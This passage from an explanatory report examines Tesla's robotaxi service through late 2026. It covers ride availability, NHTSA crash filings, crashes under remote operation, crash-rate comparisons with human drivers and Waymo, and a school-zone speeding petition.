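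| US cities or metropolitan areas | 8 (November 2026) | 15 (October 2026) |

Waymo also said in October that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla's paid-mile total is not comparable, because it measures distance and includes trips with an employee on board.

On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted that the company did not say whether this included supervised rides or testing before the service opened. If all 10 million miles were driverless, Tesla would have had to average about 1.1 million a week after October 21, twice its best week up to that date. That is possible, since its Texas registrations more than doubled over the same six weeks. But "autonomous" could also include miles driven with monitors, so the figure can't be used as a driverless total. Even 1.1 million miles a week would be less than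 a third of Waymo's spring rate.

Kothari observed that Waymo needed ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla reached that total less than 18 months after opening its service. Tesla's growth is fast, but the comparison overstates it, because Waymo's ten years include its early development, while Tesla's 18 months exclude the years it spent working on driving software before it opened in Austin.

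### Waits, detours and road limits

The small fleet made the service hard to use in the spring of 2026. A Reuters reporter checked the Austin app eight times a day for three weeks in April. No car was available in 27% of the checks. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time, and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks. Waymo had more than 250 cars in the city, about five times as many as Tesla.

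Service was worse in the new cities. In Dallas, another reporter took almost two hours to travel 5 miles from Southern Methodist University to City Hall. Finding a car took 36 minutes, and the car took another 19 to arrive. It then avoided the expressway, spent nearly 35 minutes on surface streets, and stopped at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. A support agent said the destination was in a "restricted" area, although Tesla's published map showed it inside the service area. The square mileage of a service area therefore overstates the area in which riders can be dropped off.

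On a different Dallas trip, the car missed the same left turn four times. The turn was opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs, which may have caused the software's error. The car made the turn soon after the reporter contacted a remote attendant, but it is unclear whether the attendant caused this. In Houston, a third reporter got one ride, had a second canceled, searched for another half hour without finding a car, and took an Uber home.

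These tests took place before most of the fleet existed, so they are a poor guide to waits in December. Tesla has also extended its hours, and all eight driverless markets have operated around the clock since November 12, 2026.

Tesla added cars, but its Cybercabs could not use highways. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, because of this limit, one rider's 10-minute trip in September to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, took 70 minutes. The limit most affects longer trips across the 690-square-mile zone. Tesla's Austin cars had used highways in 2025, but with an employee in the driver's seat.

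Early reviewers of the Cybercab found the ride smooth but complained of long waits, hesitant driving, and stops in the wrong place. The British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson had a worse experience, which Potter summarized in November in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. Clarkson's first car stopped around the corner from the pickup point and never moved, and a Tesla representative told him to cancel and order another. He wrote that the second ran red lights, braked for obstacles that weren't there, and kept driving after reaching his destination. One columnist's account of two bookings doesn't show how common such faults are, but in a Model Y with a monitor, an employee could have pressed the button to stop the car.

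## How safe have the robotaxis been?

Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA from July 2025 through September 2026. Three involved injuries, all classed as minor, and nobody died. News outlets have described 23 of the crashes from the first 12 months in some detail, and other road users caused 12 of those. Tesla's driverless cars appear to have injured fewer people per mile than average human drivers would have, but they have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

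### What Tesla must report and what it withheld

According to EVwire, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires Tesla to report every crash of its automated cars, including those that another driver caused. Tesla files most reports monthly, but it used the order's five-day report when a tow truck had to remove a robotaxi. Each report has a short narrative and coded fields for details such as speed, object struck and injury.

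The order does not require most companies to disclose their mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, complained about this gap in a July 2026 study. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the institute also had to discard roughly a quarter of the reported crashes, some because they were duplicates.

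For almost a year, Tesla blacked out every crash narrative as possible "confidential business information." No other operator of automated cars did this. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress and that it would "suffer financial harm." That argument looks weak now that the narratives are public, because most are a few sentences about traffic and contain little that a rival could use.

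The redactions also made some crashes look worse than they were. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* relied on the coded fields and listed a "collision with cyclist" in September 2025. The narrative describes a pedicab, a pedal-powered taxi, clipping the mirror of a Tesla stopped at a red light. Another entry, a collision "while backing," involved a vehicle other than the Tesla reversing the wrong way out of a parking aisle.

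### The 17 crashes opened in May 2026

In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older reports with the narratives visible. They cover 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all involving a Model Y with a safety monitor on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) attributed eight to other road users, seven to contact made by the software and two to teleoperators. The table divides the first two groups further.

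| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped Tesla | 6 | 0 mph |
| Another vehicle hit a slow-moving Tesla | 2 | 2 and 6 mph |
| The software hit a fixed or parked object | 5 | 1 to 18 mph |
| The software hit a dog, or a curb after a puncture | 2 | 27 and 17 mph |
| A teleoperator hit a fixed object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

Cars or trucks rear-ended three of the six stopped robotaxis at traffic signals or stop signs. A motor scooter, the pedicab and a city bus hit the other three. It is hard to see what the software could have done differently.

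Fault is less clear in one of the two slow-speed cases. A robotaxi yielding in a right-turn lane stopped, then crept forward at 2 mph while still yielding, and an SUV rear-ended it. The driver behind is normally responsible for such a crash, but Electrek asked whether the software's overly cautious driving helps cause them. A car that starts to move and then hesitates is harder to follow than one that waits. The monitor reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Gioino (2026) reported in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* that Tesla first filed this crash as property damage only and later changed it to an injury with hospitalization.

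The software's five clearest errors were all failures to judge clearance. It drove into a metal chain at a parking lot entrance, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, backed into a wooden utility pole, hit a curb while reversing into a space, and scraped a mirror on a parked tow truck. These accidents were minor, but a person standing where the pole was would also have been hit. Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped, but the narratives don't establish this because they don't specify whether the cameras missed the object or the software detected it and misjudged the gap.

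The collision with the dog and the tire puncture are harder to blame on the software. The dog ran into the intersection, and the car slowed and steered away but still hit it. The dog then ran off. In the other case, uneven pavement punctured a tire, and the car struck a curb while pulling over.

### Crashes under remote control

In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of an Austin street and would not move, so its monitor asked for support. A teleoperator took over, accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla recorded a minor injury without hospitalization. In January 2026 another teleoperator, helping a car with navigation, drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds were under the 10 mph limit on remote driving Tesla later described to Senator Markey.

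The third case happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end road, and a remote operator trying to get it out drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, this was the first report in which Tesla marked the driver as remote.

Motorhead counted five such crashes through September 2026. In four, according to the crash narratives, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, so anyone who counts crashes from the coded fields alone will attribute human errors to the software.

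Crash reports leave out remote interventions that ended safely, which explains Electrek's observation that every intervention in them ended in a collision. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over. Without that figure, the five crashes could mean that remote driving is dangerous or that it is common and mostly uneventful.

Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports filed since 2021 by Tesla's competitors Waymo and Zoox. Waymo does have a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles, but it told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla has accepted a risk from remote driving that its rivals have mostly avoided, although its low speed limits have kept the damage small so far.

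### The count through September 2026

Motorhead counts 43 crashes, 19 with a monitor and 24 in driverless cars. The individual reports support the earlier part of this count, as all 17 opened narratives involve monitors. That leaves two monitored crashes after March. Motorhead lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

The May and June cases match other accounts. Besides the crash involving the Houston stump, two crashes happened in May. A construction truck reversed into a robotaxi in Austin, and a robotaxi in Dallas drove into a thin metal chain across a parking lot entrance. The Dallas car made the same kind of error as an Austin car had eight months earlier, at nearly the same speed. In June, an SUV backed into a robotaxi in an Austin parking lot. Tesla wrote in the report's narrative that its car had stopped, but a coded field in the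 same report lists the car as backing up. EVwire reported that two other June crashes involved stationary Teslas with no passengers.

Less is public about the later crashes. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* described an incident from August, but it is unclear whether that incident is among the month's nine reports.

The third injury case, after the two in July 2025, was in Dallas in September 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the crash summary. A Model Y carrying two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider "alleged they sought medical care." Tesla classed this as a minor injury with hospitalization. That label may overstate the harm, because Tesla also used it for the monitor who went for an evaluation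 in 2025.

It is not clear how many crashes involved a Cybercab. The model entered service on September 3, so unless one crashed earlier in testing, Cybercabs were involved in at most the six driverless crashes reported for that month.

### Early crash rates and the human comparison

Critics began calculating crash rates as soon as Tesla released mileage figures. By October 2025, Tesla had reported four crashes in 250,000 miles, or one per 62,500, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. Electrek later counted nine in about 500,000 miles through November, or one per 55,000. By mid-January 2026, the count was 14 in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000.

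The mileage in these calculations is uncertain. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) pointed out that the 800,000 figure is Electrek's extrapolation from Tesla's earnings data and that Tesla has not confirmed it. Gioino put the total through November at 700,000 paid miles rather than 500,000, which would change the rate for the same nine crashes to one per 78,000 miles. Even if 800,000 is exactly right, chance makes the underlying rate uncertain, because 14 crashes are compatible with anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

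Electrek calculated that the robotaxis crashed nine times as often as human drivers, who have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. It also estimated that human drivers crash once every 200,000 miles when crashes not reported to the police are included, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate three to four times the human rate. Gioino calculated that it was four times the human rate, using Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers.

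These comparisons are unfair to Tesla for several reasons:

- **Minor contacts.** Few drivers would call the police after brushing a curb at 2 mph, but Tesla reported such a case to NHTSA. The agency estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, according to figures quoted by Tesla. Even an allowance for those is unlikely to capture every scraped mirror.
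- **How crashes are counted.** A national rate of crashes per mile counts a two-car collision once, although two drivers were in it. A fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. Counting drivers instead of crashes would move the police-reported figure from one per 500,000 miles to roughly one per 300,000.
- **Where the cars drive.** National mileage includes long stretches of highway, where crashes are less frequent per mile. The robotaxis drove almost entirely on city streets.

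Human drivers also get hit by others, so excluding crashes that were another driver's fault from Tesla's record alone would bias the comparison in Tesla's favor. The monitors also bias it in Tesla's favor, because they could stop the car before a collision.

Waymo is a fairer comparison because it files the same reports. In October 2025, Electrek calculated that Waymo had one crash per 98,600 miles, with nobody on board to intervene. At that rate, Tesla would have had about eight crashes in 800,000 miles instead of 14. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so Tesla's monitored cars probably crashed more often than Waymo's driverless ones, provided the mileage estimate is right.

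The driverless record is closer to Waymo's. Its 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles come to about one per 80,000. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about 20, a difference that chance could easily explain. Tesla's figures suggest that the driverless cars' crashes rose more slowly than their mileage, although Motorhead argued that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than mileage. The driverless cars had covered just over 380,000 miles by July 22, and six weeks later Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* reported that they had reached 1 million. They had nine crashes through July, or roughly one per 50,000 miles, and 15 in August and September, or about one per 100,000.

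### Tesla's claims of zero

On July 22, 2026, Elluswamy told investors that the driverless cars had gone those 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By then, the driverless cars had been in at least six crashes, including those involving the chain in Dallas and the stump in Houston. The claim is true only if "notable" excludes these crashes, and Tesla did not define the word.

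It was also weak evidence. If crashes occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of none is *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number. The website Live in the Future applied this formula using a human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.06 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and would have about a 35% chance of having none.

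Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report, with a much larger sample, on October 22, 2026. The available account is DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short machine-generated news item in Chinese. It puts the distance covered at 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) through October 18. Tesla claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over that distance, and estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments.

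DoNews places these miles in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, but the total suggests that Tesla did not include Bay Area trips with a driver. Tesla's driverless mileage passed 3.3 million three days later, which fits its weekly pace at the time. The company had driven about 2 million paid miles with employees on board by July, and including those would have put the total above 5 million. DoNews may have combined the mileage with a list of everywhere Tesla offers rides.

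The estimates for human drivers look reasonable. Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, close to the rate in the July calculation. Waymo reports 357 fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That implies human drivers would have about five in 3.1 million miles, compared with Tesla's estimate of four. Two other benchmarks are Waymo's figures for serious injuries and the national death rate, which is a little over one per 100 million miles.

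| Event | Expected of human drivers in 3.1 million miles | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment | 4 | 1.8% |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.7 | 52% |
| Death | 0.04 | 96% |

If the injury count really is zero, luck is a very poor explanation, because a fleet only as safe as average human drivers would have no injuries about once in 8,000 tries.

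But the Dallas pothole case falls within the period, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA as an injury. Tesla may have excluded it because the rider's account was unconfirmed, or because a pothole strike would rarely appear in the police data used for the human estimate. Either reason could be defensible, but DoNews does not define an injury, so it is unclear which rule Tesla applied.

Including the case weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The chance of one injury or fewer when nine are expected is about 0.12%, or one in 800. For one injury to be unremarkable, the human estimate would have to be nearly double the true figure. That could be so if Tesla's routes and hours are much easier than average, but nothing in the available account suggests an error that large.

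The airbag result is less decisive. It makes a rate above about three-quarters of the human rate unlikely, but the improvement could be modest or as large as Waymo's 82% reduction.

### Why the miles say almost nothing about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can go millions of miles without one whether it is safe or not. Human drivers would cause about 0.04 deaths, on average, in 3.1 million miles. A robotaxi fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 69% chance of driving that far without a death.

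A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is less deadly than average human drivers. Waymo has driven that far. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, which is about 4% of that distance even if every mile was driverless.

Data on minor crashes can't fill this gap. Software that is good at avoiding fender-benders may still fail in a rare, high-speed situation, and Tesla's driverless cars have done little high-speed driving.

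### The school-zone petition

Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner linked to three social media videos. Riders had filmed mild speeding on the service's first day in 2025, but speeding by even a few miles per hour is more dangerous where children are crossing.

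NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency opened the petition on October 9 as DP26010. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, and the resume lists no crashes or injuries. Opening a petition means only that NHTSA will evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. No decision had been reported by early December. The petition is separate from the Cybercab certification audit.
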